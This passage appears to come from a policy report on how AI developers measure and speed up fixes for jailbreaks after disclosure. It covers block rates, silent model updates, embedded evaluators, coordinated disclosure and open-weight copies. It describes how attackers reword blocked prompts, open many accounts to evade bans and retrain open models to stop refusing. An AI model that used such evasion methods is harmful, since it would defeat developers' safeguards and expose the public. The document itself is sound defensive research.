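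Customers also complain when safeguards interfere with their work. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had launched with a hidden restriction on using it to develop other advanced AI models, which Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats. The secrecy probably caused more anger than the restriction itself, but the episode shows that a restriction can draw complaints even when it affects a very small share of traffic.

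A developer may hold back even a simple technical fix because it would disrupt customers. Fable 5.1 came with a change that blocks a publicly documented way to extract Claude's reasoning and use it to train rival models. Anthropic applied the change only to new API accounts, to limit disruption to existing ones.

The cost model for software leaves this out, because a patch normally costs customers little once they have installed it. For an AI developer, let u be the money it loses each day after the fix because the fix blocks harmless requests. Its cheapest date is then the one where

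−C′(t) = λ × L′(t) − u

In the earlier invented example, leaving the flaw open cost the vendor $1,000 a day while it was secret and $4,000 a day once it was public. Suppose an AI developer faces the same losses, but its fix also blocks requests, which costs it $2,000 a day. The developer never fixes a secret flaw, because fixing it would cost more than leaving it open. If the flaw is public from the start, the developer fixes it on about day 42. Publicity therefore determines whether the developer fixes the flaw at all, as well as when. But if blocked requests cost more than $4,000 a day, the developer never fixes the flaw, even if it is public.

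The cost of retraining is a weak excuse for delay in fixing jailbreaks. The larger drawback is usually that a fix makes the model less useful, especially in subjects where harmful and harmless requests look alike. Retraining is a more serious obstacle for bias, sycophancy and other flaws in a model's general behaviour, because developers can't easily use a classifier instead, as they can for jailbreaks.

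A developer under pressure can also respond quickly by blocking too much and refining the classifier later, as Anthropic did with cybersecurity. Its recorded time to fix would be short, but much of the burden would fall on honest users whose legitimate requests were blocked.

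## Partial fixes and silent updates

Anthropic reported that a fix for Fable 5 blocked a jailbreak in 99% of cases. How much the remaining 1% matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much those attempts differ.

### What a 99% block is worth

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

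1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a jailbreak still works on 1% of attempts after a fix, an attacker has a 50% chance of success within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within about 300, which a short script could send in an afternoon. If the jailbreak used to work every time, the fix has raised the average number of attempts needed about a hundredfold, but it hasn't closed the flaw.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every wording works once in a hundred tries, or that one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. But in the second case, an attacker who keeps trying new wordings will eventually find one that always works, and can post it for others to use.

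This matters most for harmful projects that need many answers. If every wording works once in a hundred tries, a project that needs 20 answers takes about 2,000 attempts. If instead one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, it takes about 100 attempts to find one that works and another 19 for the remaining answers.

Skilled attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. The 63% figure is therefore probably too low for an expert and too high for someone who keeps pasting in a prompt the developer has already blocked.

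Monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 10%. Using ten accounts would bring it back to 63%, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the developer can link them. The developer can also train the classifier on the blocked attempts while the attacker is still trying. These measures don't stop someone who copies a jailbreak that already works.

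### Prompt, technique and class

A block rate also depends on which attempts the developer counted. A published jailbreak is a prompt, the exact text that someone posted. The technique behind it can produce any number of other prompts, and techniques that exploit the same weakness form a class. For example, Anthropic's first classifiers checked answers without looking at the requests, and more than one technique exploited this.

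| What the developer blocks | How a tester can check | What an attacker has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Send the published text again | Reword it |
| The technique | Send new prompts made by the same method | Find another method |
| The class | Try related methods that the developer hasn't seen | Find a different weakness |

Publicity pushes the developer most strongly to block the exact prompt that was published. A journalist checking a fix will probably paste in that prompt, and so will most readers. Blocking it ends the embarrassment with little work, whereas blocking the technique behind it requires producing and testing many variants, and blocking the class it belongs to may require redesigning the safeguard.

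In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a retrained classifier cut the attack success rate to less than 0.5% of its original value on techniques it had seen, but possibly only to nearly 7% on altered versions. A developer could truthfully report the first figure while attackers used altered versions and succeeded more often.

Software vendors sometimes make a similar mistake by blocking one exploit and leaving the faulty code in place. But with software, a complete patch is normally possible, and an outsider with a copy of the program can look for what the vendor missed. With a model, "fixed" may refer to any of the three levels unless the developer specifies one.

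### Stronger safeguards that testers still break

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long an expert takes to break a model's safeguards, rather than counting attempts. That time reflects whatever the expert learns along the way, so the measure doesn't assume that attempts are independent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the first system to answer forbidden biology questions. Getting the second to answer them took more than seven hours and a newly invented jailbreak. Once the expert had a working attack, the two systems answered forbidden questions at similar rates.

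The improvement is large, but the institute doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different developers. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what strong safeguards can achieve than of how fast a typical developer improves. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Progress was uneven: some recent systems could be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could be well defended on biology and much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into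 them.

That conclusion favours the inference that disclosure works on AI developers as it does on software vendors, since it means that pressure could improve a developer's safeguards if it led to more effort. It doesn't establish whether publicity leads to that effort.

More recent results on cybersecurity are less encouraging. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI disclosed in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that the institute had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks. The institute had broken GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, so there is no sign of a big improvement, although "within hours" is too vague for a proper comparison. The institute had privileged access before release, so an ordinary user would probably need longer.

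### Old jailbreaks that still work

If publicity reliably led to fixes, old public jailbreaks would stop working. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) tested this more or less by accident in *Dark LLMs*, when they tried a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. Many of the leading models they tried were still vulnerable to it. They then developed a broader version that worked on nearly all the models.

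A company that looked for public jailbreaks would probably have come across the original, since Reddit's forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks alone had about 141,000 members. Fire and colleagues also reported their own version to companies through bounty programmes and by direct contact. Several never replied, and others said such flaws were outside the scope of their programmes.

They don't name the models or give any success rates, and they report no second round of tests after contacting the companies. We therefore can't tell whether the developers had ignored the Reddit post or had blocked its wording but left the technique working. They also don't compare public jailbreaks with ones that stayed private, which might have lasted even longer. Their results are evidence against the idea that publicity is enough to get a jailbreak fixed, but they don't rule out that it speeds up fixes. The ten-minute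 jailbreak in the institute's comparison is similar evidence from a different tester, because it was also public when it worked on a leading system.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) do give success rates in an older study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They tested the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on 100 questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. They asked each question plainly, then again with AIM, the jailbreak with the most votes in a large public collection. They labelled the plain answers by hand because it is hard to judge automatically whether a model has really answered.

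| Model and type of question | Answered, March 2023 | Answered, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to break with AIM within three months, whereas GPT-3.5 answered only four fewer questions in 100, a drop that could be due to chance. Publicity can't explain the difference, because AIM was equally public for both models and OpenAI ran both. OpenAI may have put more work into its newer model, or the same change may have had less effect on the older one.

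GPT-4 also refused more of the plain questions in June, so the update may have made it more cautious in general rather than targeting AIM. If so, even the improvement in GPT-4 is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to a published jailbreak.

The 31% was a share of questions, and the researchers had set the models to give nearly repeatable answers. If GPT-4 refused a question, resending it would probably have brought another refusal, while a user with one of the other 31 questions could probably have got an answer every time. The remaining success here therefore looks concentrated in particular questions rather than spread evenly over attempts.

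### Changes that outsiders can't see

A developer can update a served model for everyone at once, so users don't have to install a patch, but the old version may disappear without anyone outside the company noticing.

Chen and colleagues wrote that it was opaque when and how OpenAI updated its models. They knew the dates of the two versions because OpenAI offered both through its API (the interface that lets outside programs use a model), but they had to guess what had changed. They thought the June version of GPT-4 probably had a stronger safety layer.

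Other behaviour changed just as much. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing, because the June version called almost every number composite. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% in March.

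An outsider who tests a jailbreak could be misled in the same way. After an update, a model might phrase its answers differently, so that an automatic grader counts them as refusals even though they still contain the forbidden information. An update made for unrelated reasons could also stop a jailbreak from working, or make an old one work again. Unless the company publishes dates and descriptions of its changes, nobody outside it can tell whether a fix was deliberate, let alone whether publicity caused it.

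Developers partly solve this problem by letting customers pin a version, which means they keep getting the same dated snapshot of a model until the developer withdraws it. Chen and colleagues could run their comparison months after the March version came out only because OpenAI still offered it. But a snapshot mainly identifies the weights, and developers make many fixes elsewhere. Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 and came back in July under the same name but with a new cybersecurity classifier. Its biology classifier changed in August. A full record would need version numbers for the classifiers and the system prompt as well.

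Change logs can fill some of the gap. OpenAI published safety results with an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. It tested for disallowed content at the lowest reasoning setting, because that covers most use, and for dangerous abilities at the highest. It also said it had applied the safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6. Customers can learn from general results like these that something has changed, but a researcher who reported a particular jailbreak can't learn from them whether it still works.

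Developers also make some changes without announcing them, as Anthropic did with the hidden restriction in Fable 5. Software vendors patch silently too. CISA's objection to this, that users may not install an unexplained update, doesn't apply to a served model. But a software patch arrives as a file, so researchers can compare it with the old file, often work out what the vendor fixed, and run the old attack against both versions. With a served model, they can compare only the answers, and they may not have access to the old version.

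Attackers can compare files too, so silence gives a software vendor little protection. An AI developer has a better security reason for silence, because attackers who don't know that a classifier has changed must find out by experiment. This reason justifies withholding technical details, but hardly the date of a fix. A developer could announce only which reported flaw it had fixed and when, much as Project Zero now announces vulnerabilities without their details.

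A recent case involving Claude Code, which is ordinary software with version numbers, shows why dates matter. The security company Wiz reported a flaw in how several coding assistants asked users to approve file changes. *Policy Pulse* notes that Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability but had added a relevant warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report arrived. The report therefore can't have caused the warning. If the change had been an undated one to a classifier, nobody could have ruled out disclosure as the cause this way.

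Cryptography might eventually make unannounced changes to a model's weights detectable. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), researchers from the company and several universities point out that users can't currently check which model has answered them. They propose that a provider commit to a model in advance and then prove that each response came from it. If the provider changed the weights, it could no longer produce valid proofs for the old commitment.

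Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, still needs 70 to 95 times the normal computing, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proofs for one response in a thousand would add about 7% to 10% to total computing, so spot checks may become practical before full coverage does. A proof would show that the model was the same as before, not that it was safe, and it would not reveal a new classifier unless the provider's commitment included the classifiers.

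### Who can check a fix

Anyone with an account can try an old jailbreak again, but a proper test requires sending hundreds of forbidden requests. That usually breaks the terms of use and may get the account banned, since the tester looks like an attacker. Government institutes avoid this problem by testing under agreements with developers. In return, they often publish results without naming the model, which protects the developer from comparisons that would put pressure on it.

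Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outside organisations often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests can't measure how quickly a developer fixes flaws that people find after release.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and can see some of its internal records, could do better. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions.

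Anthropic gave METR's six team members equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment under these terms, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The nonprofit states that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might help its competitors. That would be a weak reason for hiding the date on which it blocked a jailbreak, since a competitor could learn little from the date.

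OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Assessors get only the access that OpenAI thinks each assessment needs.

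None of the four pilots is designed to measure how quickly OpenAI fixes jailbreaks. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which is slightly less than CERT/CC's 45-day embargo for a single software vulnerability.

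The terms could also make it awkward to report when a flaw was fixed. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's staff can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer told them that a jailbreak had stayed open for four months, they would need a record to support it. But they may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

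Even so, embedded evaluators are well placed to collect these data. They could compare the date of an incoming report with the date of the first change and the results of the company's own tests, which outsiders can't see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It suggests assessing the monitoring of AI agents within the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Adding a list of jailbreak reports and fix dates to a quarterly report would take little extra work.

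*Policy Pulse* reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring yearly independent safety audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect in January 2028. Yearly audits alone are too infrequent to show how quickly a developer fixes flaws, but auditors could check the developer's own records of its fixes.

### A usable time to fix

For software, the time to patch ends on the day the vendor releases the patch. A usable equivalent end date for models is the first date on which the attack success rate on unseen variants falls below a stated threshold and stays there. Unseen variants are new prompts that use the same technique and that the developer has not had a chance to train on. The rate must stay below the threshold because a later update can reopen the flaw.

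Measuring this takes repeated tests, which could run as follows.

1. The tester records the date of private notice and the date of publication, so that others can later compare how developers respond to each.
2. Before any fix, the tester writes a large set of variants and keeps most of them secret. The developer can see whatever reaches its servers, so each round of tests needs some prompts that nobody has sent before.
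3. The tester sets rules for what counts as a successful attack, and people check a sample of the automatic grades.
4. Every week, the tester sends the published prompt, a new batch of variants, some related techniques, and harmless requests on the same subject. The tester also notes the model's version and settings.
5. The tester sometimes repeats a batch on the same day to see how much the results vary by chance.
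6. The tests continue after the success rate has fallen below the threshold, and through at least one change of model.

Repeating a batch of questions shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on opinion questions, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7% for June. The change between versions was therefore much larger than chance would explain.

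The harmless requests show whether the developer met the threshold by blocking a whole subject. If it did, the tester should report the loss of harmless answers beside the date.

The threshold determines how many variants each round needs. If 300 different variants all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. If one succeeds, the tester needs about 475 variants in total to support the same conclusion. A threshold of 0.1%, which might suit jailbreaks for biological weapons, requires about 3,000 variants with no successes. The variants have to differ substantially, because sending one blocked prompt 300 times may reveal little more than sending it once.

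The table gives an invented example with a threshold of 1% and 1,000 variants in each round. It shows only the rounds in which something changed.

| Days since publication | Published prompt succeeds | Unseen variants succeed | What the developer has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | Nothing |
| 3 | 0% | 62% | Blocked the published wording |
| 20 | 0% | 0.4% | Retrained the classifier |
| 60 | 0% | 9% | Switched to a new model |
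| 74 | 0% | 0.3% | Retrained the classifier again |

Suppose the rate then stays below 1% until the tests end on day 180. A journalist who tried only the published prompt would have reported a fix within three days. The developer might say the fix took 20 days, with some justification, since its classifier worked until the model changed. By the definition above, the time to fix is 74 days. The fairest report would also give the 20-day figure and mention the relapse, because a developer that fixed the flaw and then lost the fix has a different problem from one that did nothing for ten weeks.

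If the rate had still been above 1% on day 180, the jailbreak would count as having lasted at least 180 days, as the software studies treated vulnerabilities that had no patch when the data ended. With enough cases, researchers could estimate a hazard ratio for AI developers and compare it with Arora and colleagues' 2.37. The definition can also cover flaws with no attacker, such as bias in a hiring model. The tester would track the gap in scores between otherwise identical applicants from different groups and count the flaw as fixed when the gap stayed below a set size.

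A tester who sends a thousand forbidden requests a week will need the developer's permission. The developer will then know which account is running the tests and could give it stronger safeguards than other users get. Occasional checks from ordinary accounts would make that risky for the developer.

No public dataset appears to track jailbreaks this way. *ChatLog* (2023) used a similar method, testing ChatGPT daily and monthly on questions from 21 benchmarks, but it tested language ability, not safeguards. Chen and colleagues tested a public jailbreak, but on only two versions. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes how long experts take to break a system, which doesn't measure how long the developer takes to repair it. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the speed of developers' responses remained opaque to policymakers and the public. Without such figures, most claims about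 how fast developers fix jailbreaks will rest on the dates that developers choose to announce.

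## Flaws shared by several models and copies that cannot be updated

When several developers' models have the same flaw, each developer has to hear about it and make its own fix, so even a reliable date for one developer's fix does not show whether or when the others fixed it. People also hold copies of open-weight models that no developer can change.

### Why jailbreaks transfer

Some jailbreaks transfer, meaning that one technique works against several models, often from different developers. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes this as common. The likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, teach them to refuse by similar methods and add similar safeguards, so similar gaps tend to remain.

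Zhu and colleagues write that an attack on one system "will likely succeed on another", but they don't measure how often. Their claim may be too strong for the best-defended models. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

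When several programs have the same vulnerability, the usual cause is that they contain the same code. Many products include the font library FreeType, for example. Its maintainers can repair a flaw once, and the makers of those products can then copy the repair. (There are exceptions, such as Trojan Source, a 2021 weakness in how programming tools handle text, which affected many vendors with separate code.)

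A fix still doesn't reach every product at once. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how patches spread, looked at 80 vulnerabilities in code that two applications shared. The two applications' patches came out a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118 days apart. In the meantime, an attacker could study the earlier patch to learn about the flaw and exploit it in the application that was still unpatched.

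Jailbreaks don't come from shared code, so OpenAI can't send Google a corrected line of code. A safeguard built for one model may also fail on another. For example, a probe that reads one model's activations is useless on a different model. But developers can share examples of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier using one example of each technique, so a developer that gets a good example from a competitor has much of what it needs to start on a fix.

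### Vendors that share a vulnerability

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examines whether vendors patch faster when other vendors have the same vulnerability. It compares patch times for vulnerabilities that affected different numbers of vendors, and separates the effect of direct rivals, which sell to the same market, from that of vendors in other markets. It finds that both groups affected patch times.

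In an early conference version of *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), Arora, Forman and colleagues estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because customers compare vendors of similar products and punish the slow ones. They estimated that a separate "disclosure threat" brought it forward by about 24 days. This threat arises because any vendor that patches a shared vulnerability also reveals it to attackers, so the others risk having a public vulnerability and no patch, even if they sell quite different products. These estimates may have changed in the final version.

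These effects are large, but vulnerabilities that affect many vendors may differ from the rest. If they come from shared code more often, a vendor may release a fix quickly because someone else has already written it. The data also cover only 2000 to 2003, according to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017).

Jo examined 586 web browser vulnerabilities that vendors discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016. She found that vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, unless one vendor was too dominant. This suggests that adding competitors won't always speed up fixes. It doesn't contradict the earlier study, which instead counted the vendors affected by a given vulnerability.

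Jo explains the result with a model in which browsers are free and companies compete only on security. Some users are loyal to one browser. The rest divide among the companies in proportion to how secure each product is. If the companies are otherwise alike, each chooses this level of security:

security level = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

Here n is the number of companies, B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user, and φ measures how expensive security is. Going from two companies to eight lowers the level by about a third, because each company has a smaller share of the market to win by improving. If half of all users never switch, the level is 29% lower than if all users were willing to switch. A monopolist spends nothing on security in this model, since its users have no other company to switch to.

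### Whether rivals would hurry AI developers

The disclosure threat is probably much weaker for AI models, because a developer can silently update a model on its own servers, leaving attackers no patch to study. Competitors whose models share the flaw can leave it unfixed, and come under pressure only if someone publishes the jailbreak.

Jo's model suggests that companies don't lose customers to each other over a flaw they all share until one of them fixes it. The others then have a reason to fix it too. Suppose four equally secure chatbots each have a quarter of the users who are willing to switch, and a new jailbreak halves the security of all four. None of them gains or loses users, because the four are still equally secure. If one company then restores its chatbot's old level of security, its share of those users rises to 40% and the others fall to 20% each.

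That requires customers to know who has fixed the flaw and to care, and they are less likely to care about jailbreaks. A fix that blocks harmless requests may even send some customers to a competitor that hasn't made one. The 52-day effect is therefore probably much smaller for jailbreaks. It is more likely to carry over to prompt injection, where the customers are the victims.

Public comparisons could supply some of the missing information. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models from least to most secure, so people can direct complaints at particular companies rather than at chatbots in general. The accompanying minimum standard includes only defences that other developers already use, so a developer that falls short can hardly argue that no fix exists. One round of tests can't show whether a low rank makes a developer act sooner.

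### When to publish a shared jailbreak

A report to one developer doesn't warn the others. Suppose a jailbreak works on three models, and their developers would need 5, 20 and 60 days to block it. If a researcher tells only the fastest developer and publishes after its fix, the other two start work when the jailbreak is already public, and their models stay vulnerable for another 20 and 60 days.

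Telling all three developers at the start shortens those periods to 15 and 55 days. If the researcher instead waits to publish until all three have fixed the flaw, no model is exposed to a public jailbreak, but the slowest developer decides the publication date and has no deadline. Under CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline, only the slowest developer's model would be exposed, for 15 days, or for less if the deadline made that developer work faster.

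Companies whose models share a flaw can get different amounts of notice, as happened with two jailbreaks that CERT/CC published in April 2025. One, called Inception, worked on eight chatbots, and the other worked on seven of those eight. Five companies had 50 days' notice, but Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but its list of notified companies does not include Microsoft, which may have heard some other way.

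Readers also could not tell from the CERT/CC entry which companies had fixed anything, so customers could not have used it to punish the slowest one. CERT/CC gave the status of six companies as "unknown". It marked DeepSeek "not affected" by Inception, but also named DeepSeek's chatbot among those on which Inception worked.

### FLARE-AI

Researchers currently have to do most of the work of warning everyone affected by a flaw. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Non-disclosure terms may also make it harder for participants in the weapons bounties to tell a second developer.

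*FLARE-AI* compares 12 reporting systems. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google) and accept reports only about the company's own products. The other eight, run by security agencies, incident databases and similar bodies, accept reports about any system. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields and classify flaws in incompatible ways. Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

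In a consultation of 49 experts from 32 organisations, those who receive reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to deal with first. This is some evidence that publicity affects the organisations' priorities, though it comes from what people said and not from measured fix times. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's bounty programme include a question about whether the flaw is public or soon will be.

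FLARE-AI, the tool the researchers built in response, works as follows.

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields, and can fill in more, up to about 30.
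3. The tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, based on the models it affects.
4. The reporter downloads the report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and chooses where to send it.

The tool keeps no central store of reports, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

So far it does much less than it was designed to do. When Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026, they described it as a demo that could send reports to "a few organizations". They didn't say how many of these were AI developers. For other organizations, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the reporter had to send. Staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that doesn't mean the companies agreed to receive reports through it.

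FLARE-AI can pass a report to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, said her colleagues could check for the same flaw across platforms and issue CVE numbers and public notes.

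This provides a way to notify every developer affected by a shared jailbreak and give them a publication date. But its effect will depend largely on how many jailbreak reports CERT/CC accepts, since it declines some reports for low severity and rated even the Inception jailbreak as low.

### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The sharing is voluntary. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and worrying capabilities.

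The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer and more secure. That seems to conflict with *FLARE-AI*'s finding that developers rarely share reports with competitors. Both could be true, because outsiders wouldn't see a private exchange, and members may be more willing to share flaws their own staff find than reports from outside researchers.

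The agreement leaves out some important companies. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members run five of the eight chatbots that Inception worked on. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and the company behind Grok are not members. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, since one of the two models that FAR.AI broke for under $300 was Google's.

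Private sharing adds no disclosure pressure, because a member that ignores a competitor's warning faces no deadline or publicity. Legal concerns may also lead members to share less than they could. In a May 2026 brief, more than a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

The Forum has also proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale might help companies agree on how urgent a shared jailbreak is, though they could still have good reason to rate the same technique differently, because it is more dangerous on a model that can give expert help than on one that can't. Outside the Forum, a group that includes NVIDIA announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes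 SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

### Open-weight models

DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI run chatbots but have also published the weights of many of their models. DeepSeek can add a classifier to its chatbot or release a new model, but neither changes the copies of its models already on other people's computers.

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out any classifier or system prompt. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing, or download a version that someone else has already trained this way. They don't need a jailbreak, so publishing one gives them little they didn't already have. Publication also puts little pressure on the developer, because fixing the flaw wouldn't take any ability away from these users.

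With prompt injection, by contrast, the person running the copy wants the flaw fixed. Suppose a small firm has built an email assistant on a downloaded model. If a researcher publishes a prompt injection that works on the model, the firm can add a filter, restrict what the assistant may do, or switch to a newer model. But the developer can't make those changes for the firm, and may not know the firm exists. The warning has to reach the people who run copies, perhaps through the sites that host the models. Hugging Face, the best known of these sites, helped design FLARE-AI.

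The cost model can include copies out of the developer's reach. Let q be the share of the losses that occurs through copies the developer can still change. Its cheapest date for a fix is then the one where

−C′(t) = λ × q × L′(t)

In the earlier invented example, the vendor patched a public flaw on day 30 and a secret one on day 60. If only a quarter of the losses come through copies that the developer controls, the fixes come on day 60 and day 120 instead. The other three quarters of the losses continue after the fix until people stop using the old copies, at $30,000 a day if the flaw is public and $7,500 a day if it is secret. For a flaw like the one in the email assistant, publication could therefore do lasting harm even though it brings the fix forward.

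Old software that nobody updates causes similar trouble. Jo points out that Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the Windows vulnerability that the WannaCry ransomware exploited in May and the Petya malware exploited in June. Both still spread widely, because many machines didn't have the patch. *The Attack of the Clones* found that many computers had the patch for only one of two applications that shared code, which left them open to attack.

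However, the people who hadn't updated Windows were the victims, so they had good reason to install the patch once they understood the danger. Someone who uses an old open-weight model to plan an attack benefits from its weaknesses and will keep the old copy whatever the developer announces. Automatic updates solved much of the problem for ordinary software, but they wouldn't help here because that person could turn them off.

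Disclosure can still improve later versions. The developer might train the next model to resist the technique, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or decide not to publish its weights. A report is most useful before a release, when the developer can change the model or hold it back. After that, even a developer that responds to publicity within a day can protect only the people who choose to switch to the new version.

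## Two comparisons of how companies answered published flaws

There may be no public dataset of jailbreak fix times, but in two older cases researchers told several companies about similar flaws and later checked what each had done. One case concerned biased facial analysis, and the other a text-encoding trick that worked on both programming tools and language models. Neither was a controlled experiment, but both come closer to one than a single company's response does.

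### Gender Shades and the retest

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Stanford, tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph: IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The test set, described in the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, had photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two widely used collections of faces, so a service could score well on those collections and still do badly on darker-skinned people.

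All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, they misidentified the gender of 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of these women, but of no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

The researchers then followed a procedure much like coordinated disclosure in software. On 19 December 2017 (22 December according to MIT Media Lab), they sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. On 9 February 2018, *The New York Times* reported the results with the names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

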